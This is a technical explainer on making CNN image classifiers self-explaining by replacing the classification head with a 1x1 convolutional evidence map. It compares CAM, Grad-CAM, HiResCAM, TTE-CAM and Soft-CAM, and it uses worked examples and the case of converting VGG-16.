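# Building self-explaining image classifiers by replacing the classification head with a convolutional evidence map

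## How an image classifier reaches its decision, and what an evidence map changes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, for example "healthy retina" or "diabetic retinopathy". Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are a standard way to build one. A CNN passes the image through a long series of layers, most of which slide small grids of learned weights across the previous layer's output. A short final block then turns the result into one score per class. The network returns a label and a probability without an explanation, so a doctor who disagrees with the label cannot check how the network reached it.

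The usual way to explain an image classifier's decision is with a heat map, which a separate procedure computes after training. Alternatively, a small change to the network's final block can make it score every position in the image for every class and compute its answer from those scores alone. The grid of scores then also serves as the explanation.

### From pixels to a class label

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network from the family that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced. Suppose it receives a retinal photograph of 512×512 pixels. The layers before the final block, called the backbone, shrink the image by a factor of 32 in each direction and output a feature map, which is a grid of 16×16 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. Each number measures how strongly one visual pattern appears around that cell. The network learns these patterns in training, and nobody specifies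 them by hand. For the network's standard 224×224-pixel input, the grid is only 7×7. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper, lists these layer sizes.

At this stage the network still retains the rough layout of the image. If a small haemorrhage is in the upper left of the retina, the values for the patterns it matches are high in the upper-left cells.

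The final block, or classification head, begins with global average pooling, which replaces each of the 2,048 channels by its mean over the 256 cells:

$$\bar z_k = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i,j} z_k(i,j)$$

A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all inputs, then turns the 2,048 means into one score for each class $c$:

$$s_c = \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_k^c\,\bar z_k + b_c$$

These scores are called logits. The last function, softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. With two classes and logits of 2.0 and 0.0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

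The pooling step averages each channel over its 256 cells, which reduces 524,288 numbers to 2,048 and discards their positions. Suppose one channel has the value 8 in a single cell and zero everywhere else. Its mean is about 0.031, and it would be the same if the 8 were in any other cell, or if every cell held 0.031. Shuffling the 256 cells into any order would leave the logits unchanged, so the pooled values can't show where the evidence was. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, considered this an advantage because pooling "sums out the spatial information", which makes the classifier more robust when an object shifts within the frame.

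### Scoring the cells before averaging them

The alternative head does the weighting first, by means of a 1×1 convolution. An ordinary convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, say 3×3 cells. A 1×1 convolution uses one cell at a time and applies the same weights at all of them. In effect it is a fully connected layer that runs 256 times, once on each cell's 2,048 numbers:

$$A_c(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_k^c\, z_k(i,j) + b_c$$

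The resulting 16×16 grid is called the evidence map for class $c$, and the convolutional layer that produces it is called the evidence layer. A network that grades a disease on five levels has five such maps. The simplest way to get a prediction is to average each map into a logit and apply softmax as before.

Pooling and a fully connected layer are both linear, so with the same weights their order can be swapped without changing the logits. The averaging now happens later, and the class score still doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence lies. But the builder gains an intermediate result that a person can read. If the logit for disease is 2.0, the 256 scores behind it add up to 512. If twelve cells around a haemorrhage hold 30 each, they supply 360 of the 512. The ordinary head never computes this breakdown by location, because its 2,048 means measure only how much of each pattern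 the whole image contains.

The evidence map has limited spatial precision. Neighbouring cells lie 32 pixels apart, which is coarse for a lesion a few pixels wide, and each cell's receptive field (the part of the input image that can influence it) is much larger than the 32×32 tile it covers on screen. The evidence layer also explains only the last step of the decision, not why the backbone produced the 2,048 numbers at each cell.

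Post-hoc explanation methods produce heat maps for a finished network without changing the network or its predictions. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such method, class activation mapping (CAM), which weights the last feature maps by the head's weights for a class. A later method, Grad-CAM, gets the weights from gradients, which measure how fast the class score changes as each channel changes. Score-CAM masks the image in many ways and measures how the score changes. A self-explaining classifier, by contrast, computes its predictions from the map and can't make them without it.

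*TTE-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) makes the same distinction and calls post-hoc maps "inherently unfaithful" because they do not drive the output. (Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on.) That claim is too strong when the head is pooling plus a single fully connected layer. In that case, CAM's map and the evidence map are the same apart from the constant $b_c$, and *TTE-CAM* reports that its built-in maps are identical to CAM's. The new head then guarantees that the displayed map stays consistent with the decision, but it does not improve the map. When a post-hoc map relies on gradients, or the head has several layers, the map can differ from the model's actual computation.

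### Rudin's case for building the explanation in

Rudin (2018) argues against keeping an ordinary classifier and explaining it afterwards, in a paper that work on self-explaining classifiers still cites, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). The paper argues that an explanation that matched the model's computation perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones.

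Even a stand-in model that reproduces another model's outputs may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

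For images, the complaint is instead that a saliency map shows where the network found something but not how the network used what it found there. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose saliency maps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, which is the usual defense of black boxes. The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reworking the data brought significant gains. For images, Rudin has less evidence, mainly from prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. Rudin also conjectures that,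 because finite data often permit many models of nearly equal accuracy, a large enough set of them probably contains an interpretable one. This gives a builder a reason to look for such a model but doesn't guarantee finding one. Rudin acknowledges that the search takes more expertise and computing, but considers it worthwhile when the stakes are high.

The fidelity argument is aimed at separate models that imitate a black box, so it has little force against CAM on a one-layer head, which reuses the classifier's own weights and accounts for the entire logit except for a constant. The husky objection does apply to evidence maps, though in a weaker form. Each map averages to its class's logit, so two classes with different logits cannot have identical maps, but the map does not show which pattern in a cell produced the score. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review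 of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that a heat map is not a complete explanation of a network.

Knowing only where a classifier finds its evidence can still be useful. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine, not disease. A map that highlights the lettering exposes this, though Rudin concedes that a post-hoc map would have exposed it too.

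### Where the method came from

Most of the parts of this design are more than ten years old. Early image networks flattened the feature map into one long vector and fed it to very large fully connected layers. In VGG-11, one of these layers needs a 25,088×4,096 matrix and almost 400 MB of memory, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In December 2013, Lin and colleagues replaced these layers with one map per class and fed the average of each map directly to softmax. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was 10.41%, compared with 11.59% with a fully connected layer in place of the averaging. They also displayed the maps, and the strongest values fell roughly on the object. Their network was already a self-explaining classifier by the definition above, but its maps could not hold negative evidence because the last layer set negative values to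 zero.

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed that the fully connected layers of existing classifiers can be treated as convolutions, so that a trained network outputs a grid of class scores. They wanted to label every pixel, and they trained on images with pixel-level labels. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, learned the score grid using only labels for whole images, by taking the highest score anywhere in the grid as the score for the image. They had released a first version as a technical report in June 2014.

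CAM followed in December 2015. Its new observation was that a classifier with pooling and one fully connected layer already contains a map for every class, and that the head's weights are enough to recover it. For networks with larger heads, Zhou and colleagues first had to remove the heads and retrain. Accuracy fell by 1–2% in most cases, but the error of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6% to 51.1% until they added two convolutional layers to compensate.

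Aubreville, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of Deep Learning Algorithms for Malignancy Detection*, came close to the present design with a network that detects squamous cell carcinoma in microscope images of the mouth and vocal folds. Its decision branch was conventional, with a pretrained backbone, average pooling over the round field of view, one fully connected layer and softmax. It reached 91.63% accuracy on the mouth images, against 88.34% for an older method that classified small patches. At inference, they attached a second branch just before the pooling. This branch applied the same fully connected weights and a softmax at every cell, producing a 17×17 map of class probabilities. CAM had already reused the head's weights to make a map, but the mask in the pooling step, which restricts the average to cells inside the round field of view, was new.

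The decision still did not come from the map, and the two can disagree because the map applies a softmax to each cell separately. Take three cells whose logits favour carcinoma by 1, 1 and −5. The map shows carcinoma probabilities of 73%, 73% and 1%, so two of the three cells favour carcinoma. The decision branch averages the logits first, which gives a margin of −1 and a carcinoma probability of 27%. Aubreville and colleagues noticed a similar effect in one patient's images, where low-contrast regions showed higher carcinoma probabilities in the map but did not influence the overall result.

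For lung scans, *Explainable AI For COVID-19 CT Classifiers* (2021) replaced the classification layer with a 1×1 convolution, so that the network learned the map during training. Sparse BagNet (2023) used a backbone in which each cell draws on a small patch of the image, and added a penalty that pushes most of the map towards zero. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026) turned this design into a method for converting standard networks, including those with several fully connected layers, and widened the choice of penalties. *Self-Explainable Machine Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Tübingen, traces how Soft-CAM grew out of Sparse BagNet. TTE-CAM (March 2026) copies the weights of a trained head into the evidence layer, so no retraining is necessary. Compared with the work of 2013 to 2021, the recent papers contribute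 the conversion of networks already in use, control over what the map looks like, and systematic comparison with post-hoc methods, but little new architecture.

### The order of decisions

A builder starts with the head of the existing network, because its shape determines whether the old weights can be transferred unchanged. The builder then chooses a rule for turning a map into a class score. Lin and colleagues took the mean and Oquab and colleagues the maximum, and the choice affects what a high-scoring cell means. The backbone determines how many cells the map has and how much of the image each cell draws on, so a builder who needs to point at tiny lesions may have to replace it, whichever head they use. Next, the builder decides whether to keep the old weights or retrain, with or without a penalty on the map. Finally, the builder tests whether hiding the high-scoring regions lowers the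 model's confidence and whether those regions match what experts have marked.

The last step is displaying the maps, and a poor display can undo the earlier steps. A user who sees only the map for the predicted class can't tell whether another class's map looks the same, as the flute map did in Rudin's husky example.

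## Converting a head with one linear layer

ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet all end in global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer. For these networks, a short proof shows why the pooling can move behind the linear layer. Each weight $w_k^c$ is the same for all cells, so it can move inside the sum over cells, and the two sums can then change places. The bias can move inside as well, because the mean of $N$ copies of $b_c$ is $b_c$. With $N$ cells in the feature map (256 in the retinal example), this gives

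$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} z_k(i,j)\right) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c\, z_k(i,j) + b_c\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A_c(i,j)$$

The mean of the evidence map is therefore the original logit.

The argument holds only if the network takes a true mean over the cells and the head is purely linear. If the builder sums the cells without dividing, every logit becomes 256 times too large, and softmax returns near-certainty for almost any image. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) points out that some networks, such as GoogLeNet and EfficientNet, have a dropout layer just before the classifier. This layer doesn't affect the conversion of a finished network, because dropout switches off random features only during training.

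Researchers used this identity years before the recent papers. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, already treat it as known. *Weakly-supervised fire segmentation by visualizing intermediate CNN layers* (2021) rearranges the same sums to put a 1×1 convolution before the pooling, then thresholds the resulting network's last maps to outline the fire. *Explainable AI For COVID-19 CT Classifiers* (2021) also makes the swap. Its classifier reached 89.23% accuracy on a public set of 2,034 lung scans, compared with 53.72% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper credits the gap to a separate module that combines the slices of each scan. The swap can't account for it, because it leaves the function unchanged.

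### A 2×2 example

An example feature map has four cells and two channels. The disease class has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The healthy class has weights −1 and 1 and no bias.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Disease map | Healthy map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Top right | 3 | 1 | 5.5 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
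| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The ordinary head uses only the two channel means. Its disease logit is 2×1 − 1×1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and its healthy logit is −1×1 + 1×1 = 0. The converted head computes the values in the last two columns for each cell, then averages each column to get the same logits, 1.5 and 0. Softmax then gives a disease probability of $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+1)$, or about 0.82, for both heads.

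Only the second route shows that the top-right cell supplied most of the disease score and that the two bottom cells counted against it. A non-linear step can easily break the match between the two routes. For example, if the builder sets negative cells to zero before averaging, the logits become 2.0 and 0.75 and the probability drops to 0.78.

### Converting ResNet-50

For a trained ResNet-50 with $C$ classes, the procedure has five steps.

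1. Keep the backbone and its weights. Remove the average pooling and the flattening step that follows it. In PyTorch's Torchvision library the flattening is a line in the model's forward function and not a layer of its own, so the builder has to write a new forward function.
2. Create a 1×1 convolution with 2,048 input channels, $C$ output channels, a stride of 1 and a bias.
3. Copy the weights. The fully connected layer stores them as a $C$×2,048 matrix and the convolution expects $C$×2,048×1×1, so the reshaping only adds two dimensions of length one. The $C$ biases carry over as they are.
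4. Average each output map over its cells and pass the means to softmax. Return the maps along with the logits.
5. Switch both networks to evaluation mode, run them on the same images and compare the logits.

The original and converted heads should produce the same logits, apart from rounding error caused by adding the same numbers in a different order. Comparing accuracies is too weak a check, since many errors leave the top class unchanged. Comparing probabilities can also miss a bug that shifts every logit by the same amount, because such a shift doesn't change the output of softmax.

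The conversion adds no parameters, so a five-class head still has 10,245. On a 16×16 grid, the last layer performs about 2.6 million multiplications instead of 10,240, which is still few compared with the billions in the backbone.

### Whether the bias belongs in the map

A 1×1 convolution adds $b_c$ to every cell, whereas CAM leaves the bias out. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) keeps the bias in the logit but omits it from the map. In the 2×2 example, the disease map without its bias is 2, 5, −2, −1. Its mean is 1.0, and the bias of 0.5 is added after averaging.

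The signs here are the same whether the bias is inside or outside the map. With a bias of 1.5, however, the bottom-right cell would be 0.5 with the bias inside and −1 with it outside. In a display that paints positive cells red and negative cells blue, that cell would then change colour even though the model is the same.

The bias can be included in the map or kept separate, and there is a reasonable case for each. It is the score a class would get from an image in which the backbone detected nothing. It doesn't come from any location, so spreading it over the map makes empty cells appear to contain evidence. Including it, however, lets the map account for the whole logit. A builder can get both benefits by computing the map with the bias included, subtracting it before colouring the cells, and printing it as a separate number beside the map. Deleting the bias from a trained network is a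 mistake because it changes the predictions. In the example, the disease logit would fall to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73.

Softmax creates a deeper ambiguity, which moving the bias does not remove. Adding 2 to both biases in the example makes every cell of the disease map positive (4.5, 7.5, 0.5, 1.5) but leaves the probability at 0.82. Kim and colleagues raise this objection to CAM. Oh and Noh show that the weights can be shifted in the same way, with worse results because the change then varies from cell to cell. If the weight of channel 2 rises by 3 for both classes, the disease map becomes 2.5, 8.5, 4.5, 2.5, and the bottom-left cell changes from evidence against disease to strong evidence for it. The logits are now 4.5 and 3, which still differ by 1.5, so the probability is still 0.82.

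Training doesn't determine the part of the weights that all classes share either. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has zero gradient along any change that is the same for all classes, so this part keeps its initial value, reduced somewhat if the builder uses weight decay.

The difference between two classes' maps does not have this problem. The disease map minus the healthy map is 3.5, 7.5, −3.5, −1.5 both before and after the change to channel 2, and its mean, 1.5, determines the probability. For a two-class model, this difference is therefore the safer map for reading signs, though the difference between the two biases is still spread across it.

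Both papers propose larger remedies. Kim and colleagues redesign the head so that each cell holds a probability, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Oh and Noh keep the softmax head for the decision and train a second head, with an independent yes-or-no output for each class, to produce the map. In one of their tests, which keeps the highlighted parts of the image and dims the rest, the average loss of confidence on bird photographs fell from 44.17% to 13.86% with ResNet-50. On car photographs with VGG-16, it rose from 31.45% to 43.58%. An evidence layer is meant to produce the decision from the displayed map, and this design no longer does that.

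### TTE-CAM's results

TTE-CAM, named for "test-time explainability", applies the conversion to two medical tasks: separating retinal photographs without diabetic retinopathy (grade 0) from those with any degree of it (grades 1 to 4), and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each task, Djoumessi and Berens trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and took the version with the best validation accuracy. They then converted it by copying the weights, as above, with no further training.

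Accuracy stayed at 0.899 on the retinal photographs and 0.953 on the X-rays. The area under the curve (the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one) stayed at 0.923 and 0.988. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code is correct.

Soft-CAM is a more informative comparison. Djoumessi and Berens trained its converted ResNet-50 on the same two tasks, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Without any penalty on the map, it reached 0.899 and 0.942, against 0.899 and 0.953 for the ordinary network. The two versions compute the same function and have the same gradients, so the new head can't have caused the lower X-ray figure. The likely cause is chance differences between training runs, such as the last layer's starting weights and the order of the images. A builder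 who already has a validated network can avoid that risk by copying its weights.

The maps matched CAM's and, according to the authors, were competitive with those of four other post-hoc methods. On the retinal photographs, 33% of the regions that CAM ranked highest overlapped with marked lesions, compared with 39% for Grad-CAM, even though the two methods should produce the same map on a ResNet. *Grad-CAM* (2016) proves that the method is a generalisation of CAM, and the example shows why. The disease score changes by 2/4 = 0.5 for each unit of channel 1 in any cell, and by −0.25 for channel 2. Weighting the channels by these gradients gives the map 0.5, 1.25, −0.5, −0.25, which is CAM's map divided by four, and rescaling for display removes that factor. The gap in the scores must therefore come from the software or the processing of the maps, such as the choice of layer or the treatment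 of negative values.

Copying works only if the head takes one input per channel of the feature map. ResNet and DenseNet meet this condition. VGG, which has several fully connected layers, does not, and TTE-CAM excludes it.

### What "built-in" adds

Djoumessi and Berens classify the original ResNet-50 as a black box and the converted one as self-explaining, even though both make the same predictions and CAM can produce the same map from the original.

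Boubekki and Clemmensen use the same identity to reach the opposite conclusion. Their first theorem states that CNN classifiers are already self-explainable models. They define a self-explainable model as one that compares image features with prototypes, which are vectors that stand for recognisable concepts, and combines the similarity scores in some simple way. An ordinary CNN fits this definition if each class's weight vector counts as a prototype, the weighted sum as the similarity, and average pooling as the way of combining. By that reasoning, a CNN is already self-explainable before TTE-CAM converts it.

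Both sides are right about the arithmetic and disagree only about whether a self-explaining program must compute the map as a step in computing its answer. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that only a proof can show that an explanation method is faithful to a type of model. They give a proof that covers CAM on ResNets and recommend that combination for sensitive applications.

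Draelos and Carin also identify a case where the choice of post-hoc tool matters, even with a single linear layer. Some networks have no pooling and feed the flattened feature map straight into the fully connected layer, so every cell has its own weights. A 1×1 convolution can't reproduce this head because it applies the same weights everywhere. The class score is still a sum over cells, and their method, HiResCAM, recovers each cell's exact share by multiplying features and gradients cell by cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the cells first and can highlight places that did not raise the score. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had found lung abnormalities using the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM located the evidence in the lungs.

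The map accounts exactly for the class score, but Boubekki and Clemmensen warn that a high-scoring cell may not closely resemble a typical member of the class. In a ResNet-34 trained on three image collections, they measured the cosine similarity between each class's weight vector and the pooled features of that class's images, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The averages were between 0.46 and 0.51, and rose to between 0.79 and 0.93 when they replaced the weight vector with the centre of the class's own features. A class's weights point in a direction that separates it from the other classes, and typical members of the class may lie some way off that direction. A cell can therefore score highly for "disease" because it looks unlike healthy tissue, without closely resembling a typical lesion.

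*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) describes KMEx, a conversion that does produce a new model. KMEx groups the pooled features of each class's training images into clusters and assigns a new image to the class of the nearest cluster centre, so its predictions can differ from the original network's. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's tests with five clusters per class, accuracy stayed at 99.4% on handwritten digits and fell from 86.1% to 85.6% on a set of ten everyday object classes. KMEx comes closer than TTE-CAM to replacing the black box, but it works on pooled features and so does not show where in the image the evidence lies.

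Papers on these conversions mostly claim practical advantages. Djoumessi and Berens stress that TTE-CAM produces its explanation in a single forward pass, whereas Grad-CAM needs a separate pass for each class and Score-CAM needs several. This saves almost no computation compared with CAM, which also needs only one pass and a weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues advertised classification and localisation in a single forward pass in 2015. The converted model's map is as deterministic as its prediction, but this is also true of CAM's map.

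Not needing a separate tool is a more substantial benefit. A post-hoc script can read the wrong layer, load outdated weights or pick the wrong class, and still produce a plausible heat map. When the map is an output of the deployed model, an assessor can average its cells and check that the result equals the logit. This check works only on the raw values. Kim and colleagues point out that CAM's usual display steps, which drop the negative values and divide by the maximum, are not part of the computation the network learned. If the same steps are applied to an evidence map, its cells no longer average to the logit used for the decision.

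The last advantage is that the builder can shape the map during training. *Explainable AI For COVID-19 CT Classifiers* gives this as a reason for the swap, arguing that CAM's map cannot be viewed during training because the weights keep changing. That overstates the difficulty, since a builder can compute CAM with the current weights at any step. Draelos and Carin note that maps of this kind can be used in training without an extra backward pass. The evidence layer makes this more convenient because the network already computes the map that a penalty would act on. Once the builder adds such a penalty and retrains, the proof that the network matches the original no longer applies, so both its accuracy and its maps need new tests.

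## Converting a head with several layers

Some classification heads have two or three linear layers with a non-linear function between them, usually ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Averaging before a ReLU gives a different result from averaging after it, so the proof for a single linear layer does not apply.

The 2×2 feature map from the earlier example shows this. Reading from top left to bottom right, channel 1 holds 1, 3, 0, 0 and channel 2 holds 0, 1, 2, 1. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(channel 1 − channel 2). If the head pools first, both channel means are 1 and the unit outputs ReLU(0) = 0. If it pools last, the differences in the four cells are 1, 2, −2 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 1, 2, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.75. If the next layer gives this unit a weight of 2 for disease and 0 for healthy, and nothing else contributes, the disease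 probability is 0.50 in the original order (pooling first) and 0.82 with pooling last.

For a single hidden unit, the mean of the ReLU outputs is never smaller than the ReLU of the mean, and the two are equal only when the unit's input doesn't change sign from cell to cell. The next layer can give the unit a positive or a negative weight, so the logits can move in either direction and no fixed correction will restore them. The order also affects what the unit detects. It responds to channel 1 exceeding channel 2 on average over the whole image if pooling comes first, and to channel 1 exceeding channel 2 anywhere if pooling comes last. Pooling last is arguably what a builder looking for small lesions wants, but it changes what the original network learned to detect.

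This mistake is easy to miss because the weights may fit. Torchvision's MobileNetV3, for example, pools globally and then applies two linear layers with a non-linear function between them. A builder can copy both layers into 1×1 convolutions without getting an error, and the new network will return plausible probabilities that differ from the original's. Comparing the two networks' logits reveals the problem. TTE-CAM's condition for copying weights, one classifier input per channel, is necessary but not sufficient, because MobileNetV3 meets it and the conversion still changes the output.

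### The dense layers of VGG-16

VGG-16 does not meet even that condition. For a 224×224 image, its backbone outputs a 7×7 grid with 512 channels. The network has no global average pooling. It flattens the grid into 7×7×512 = 25,088 values and passes them through three fully connected (or dense) layers, with 4,096, 4,096 and $C$ outputs for $C$ classes. Each of the 4,096 units in the first layer computes

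$$h_m = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k=1}^{512} w_k^m(i,j)\, z_k(i,j) + b_m\right)$$

Each hidden unit has a different set of 512 weights for each of the 49 cells. A 1×1 convolution cannot reproduce this because it uses the same set at every cell. In a chest X-ray, a head with per-cell weights could treat a dense patch where the heart normally lies differently from the same patch near the top of a lung.

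Djoumessi and Berens say they exclude VGG from TTE-CAM because of the mismatch between 512 channels and 25,088 inputs. The ReLU is another obstacle. The sum in brackets splits into 49 contributions, one per cell, but the ReLU's output can't be split this way because whether one cell's contribution counts depends on what the other 48 add.

### Three possible replacements

A builder can keep the old weights or get a map that has the backbone's full resolution and whose cells add up to the class score, but not both. The table compares three replacement heads for a two-class VGG-16. The original dense head has 119.6 million parameters, 102.8 million of them in its first layer.

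| | 7×7 convolution, then 1×1 layers | Stack of 1×1 convolutions with ReLU | Single 1×1 convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the head | 119.6 million | 18.9 million | 1,026 |
| Map from a 224×224 image | 1×1 | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| Map from a 512×512 image | 10×10 | 16×16 | 16×16 |
| Do the old weights transfer? | Yes, all of them | Not in the first layer; later layers can serve as a starting point | No |
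| Retraining | None at 224×224; probably needed for larger images | Needed | Needed |
| Position information lost | Where the evidence lies within each window of 224×224 pixels | Where a cell lies in the image, and how cells combine | The same as for the stack |

The 7×7 convolution comes from Long and colleagues, who observed that a dense layer is a convolution whose kernel covers its entire input. The 25,088 weights of each hidden unit become a 7×7 kernel over 512 channels, and the two later layers become 1×1 convolutions. On a 224×224 image, the kernel fits in only one position, so the output matches the original exactly. But the resulting map has only one cell, so it can't show which parts of the image support a class.

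Larger images give larger maps. The backbone turns a 512×512 image into a 16×16 grid, on which a 7×7 kernel fits in 10×10 places. Each of the 100 outputs corresponds to running the original classifier on one 224×224 window, and neighbouring windows start 32 pixels apart. VGG pads the borders of its input with zeros, so a window cut out and processed alone gives slightly different values. Processing the whole image at once saves time because the windows share computation. Long and colleagues report that AlexNet takes 1.2 milliseconds for one 227×227 image and 22 milliseconds for a 10×10 grid from a 500×500 image, more than five times faster than processing the windows separately.

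The 10×10 map is a blurry explanation. Each cell covers about a fifth of the image's area. A small lesion near the centre falls inside 49 of the 100 windows, so it can raise nearly half the map, while a lesion in the extreme corner falls inside only one window. Averaging the map into a class score therefore gives the centre of the image far more weight than the corners. Padding the grid with three rings of zeros restores a 16×16 map, but the cells at the edge then depend on a kind of empty input that the old weights were not trained on.

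Torchvision's VGG-16 accepts images of any reasonable size because it averages the feature map down to 7×7 before flattening it. A network fine-tuned on 512×512 images has therefore learned weights for the averaged cells, so a 7×7 convolution on the full 16×16 grid will not reproduce its scores. Any replacement head must omit this averaging step for the map to keep the backbone's resolution.

The stack of 1×1 convolutions has as many layers as the old head but applies them to each cell separately. It takes a cell's 512 values through two layers of 4,096 units to one score per class, and the model then averages each class's scores over the cells to get the logit. The ReLUs make each cell's score a non-linear function of its features, but the logit is still the plain mean of the map because they act within cells, before the averaging. The head still needs the ReLUs, because without them its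 three linear layers, with 18.9 million parameters, could express no more than a single layer with 1,026.

The old first layer's weights don't fit the new one, which has 512×4,096 weights, a forty-ninth of the original number. The later layers have the right shape, but they were trained on hidden units that combined all 49 positions, so they are at best a starting point for training. On a 16×16 grid, the converted head needs about 4.8 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 80 billion in the backbone.

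Replacing the whole head with a single 1×1 convolution removes the hidden layers and makes VGG-16 end like a ResNet. "Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization", which introduced CAM, made a similar change to older networks. Each cell's score can then be split further into 512 channel contributions, which the stack does not allow. The backbone has to supply features that a linear layer can use, so the builder should retrain it along with the head.

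With either 1×1 design, the head can no longer weight a pattern by its position in the image, although the backbone may pass on some information about position through its zero padding. The head also cannot respond to combinations, such as one sign in the upper left together with another in the lower right, unless both signs already influence the same cell. This is probably a small loss for diseases whose signs mean much the same wherever they appear. It could matter more where normal anatomy in one place looks like disease in another.

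The single layer is the sensible first choice for most medical datasets because it has few parameters to overfit and gives the more detailed explanation. The stack is worth trying if accuracy drops.

### What Soft-CAM did with VGG-16

Soft-CAM is the main published example of converting VGG-16 for medical images, but its description of the new head is inconsistent. Djoumessi and Berens write that they replaced each fully connected layer with an "equivalent" 1×1 convolution. A layer with $b_1$ inputs and $b_2$ outputs became a convolution of size $b_1×b_2×1×1$, "preserving the original parameter count and model capacity". They also report that a 512×512 image gives a 16×16 map.

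For the second and third layers, the parameter count works out. A dense layer from 4,096 to 4,096 units and a 1×1 convolution with 4,096 input and output channels have the same 16.8 million parameters. For the first layer, the claims conflict:

- If $b_1$ is 25,088, the parameter count stays the same, but the convolution needs a feature map with 25,088 channels. Flattening the grid would supply them, and would leave a map of one cell.
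- If $b_1$ is 512, the convolution fits the backbone and gives a 16×16 map. The layer then shrinks from 102.8 million parameters to 2.1 million.
- A 7×7 convolution with padding would keep both the parameter count and the 16×16 map, but it is not a 1×1 convolution.

The paper leaves the first layer unclear. The confusion may arise because it elsewhere lists VGG among networks that apply global average pooling before several fully connected layers. If VGG did pool that way, its first dense layer would have 512 inputs and the parameter count would be right. Calling the whole network "equivalent" would still be wrong, because moving the average past the ReLUs changes the output. Anyone rebuilding the model can check the shape of the first layer in the code Djoumessi and Berens have published.

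The 512-channel reading seems the most likely, since it is the only one that gives both a 1×1 convolution and a 16×16 map. The new head would then have about 16% of the parameters of the old one. Soft-CAM fine-tuned the converted networks on each dataset and did not rely on the old head's outputs, so the discrepancy doesn't invalidate its results, but it does change their interpretation. On this reading, the converted VGG was about as accurate as the original despite having a much smaller head, probably because the tasks never needed such a large one.

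### Grad-CAM on dense heads

Leaving the VGG head alone and applying Grad-CAM is less work than converting it, but Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, which is harmless on a ResNet, causes errors on a dense head. For a class score $s_c$ and a grid of $N$ cells, Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial z_k(i,j)}$$

In VGG the gradient differs from cell to cell, and the average hides the differences.

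Suppose a dense layer takes channel 2 of the 2×2 example as input, with the values 0, 1, 2, 1, and its weights are 2 in the two top cells and 0 in the two bottom cells. The score is 2, and all of it comes from the top-right cell. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1 and displays 0, 1, 2, 1, so the brightest cell is at the bottom left, where the layer's weight is zero. HiResCAM skips the averaging and correctly gives 0, 2, 0, 0.

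Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a full-size version of this example. They removed the last pooling step from a VGG-16-like network, which left a final grid of 14×14, and permanently set the first dense layer's weights for the bottom nine rows to zero. The remaining rows still draw on pixels below them, but tracing the connections back to the image showed that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the network's output. After training on ImageNet, the network put the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

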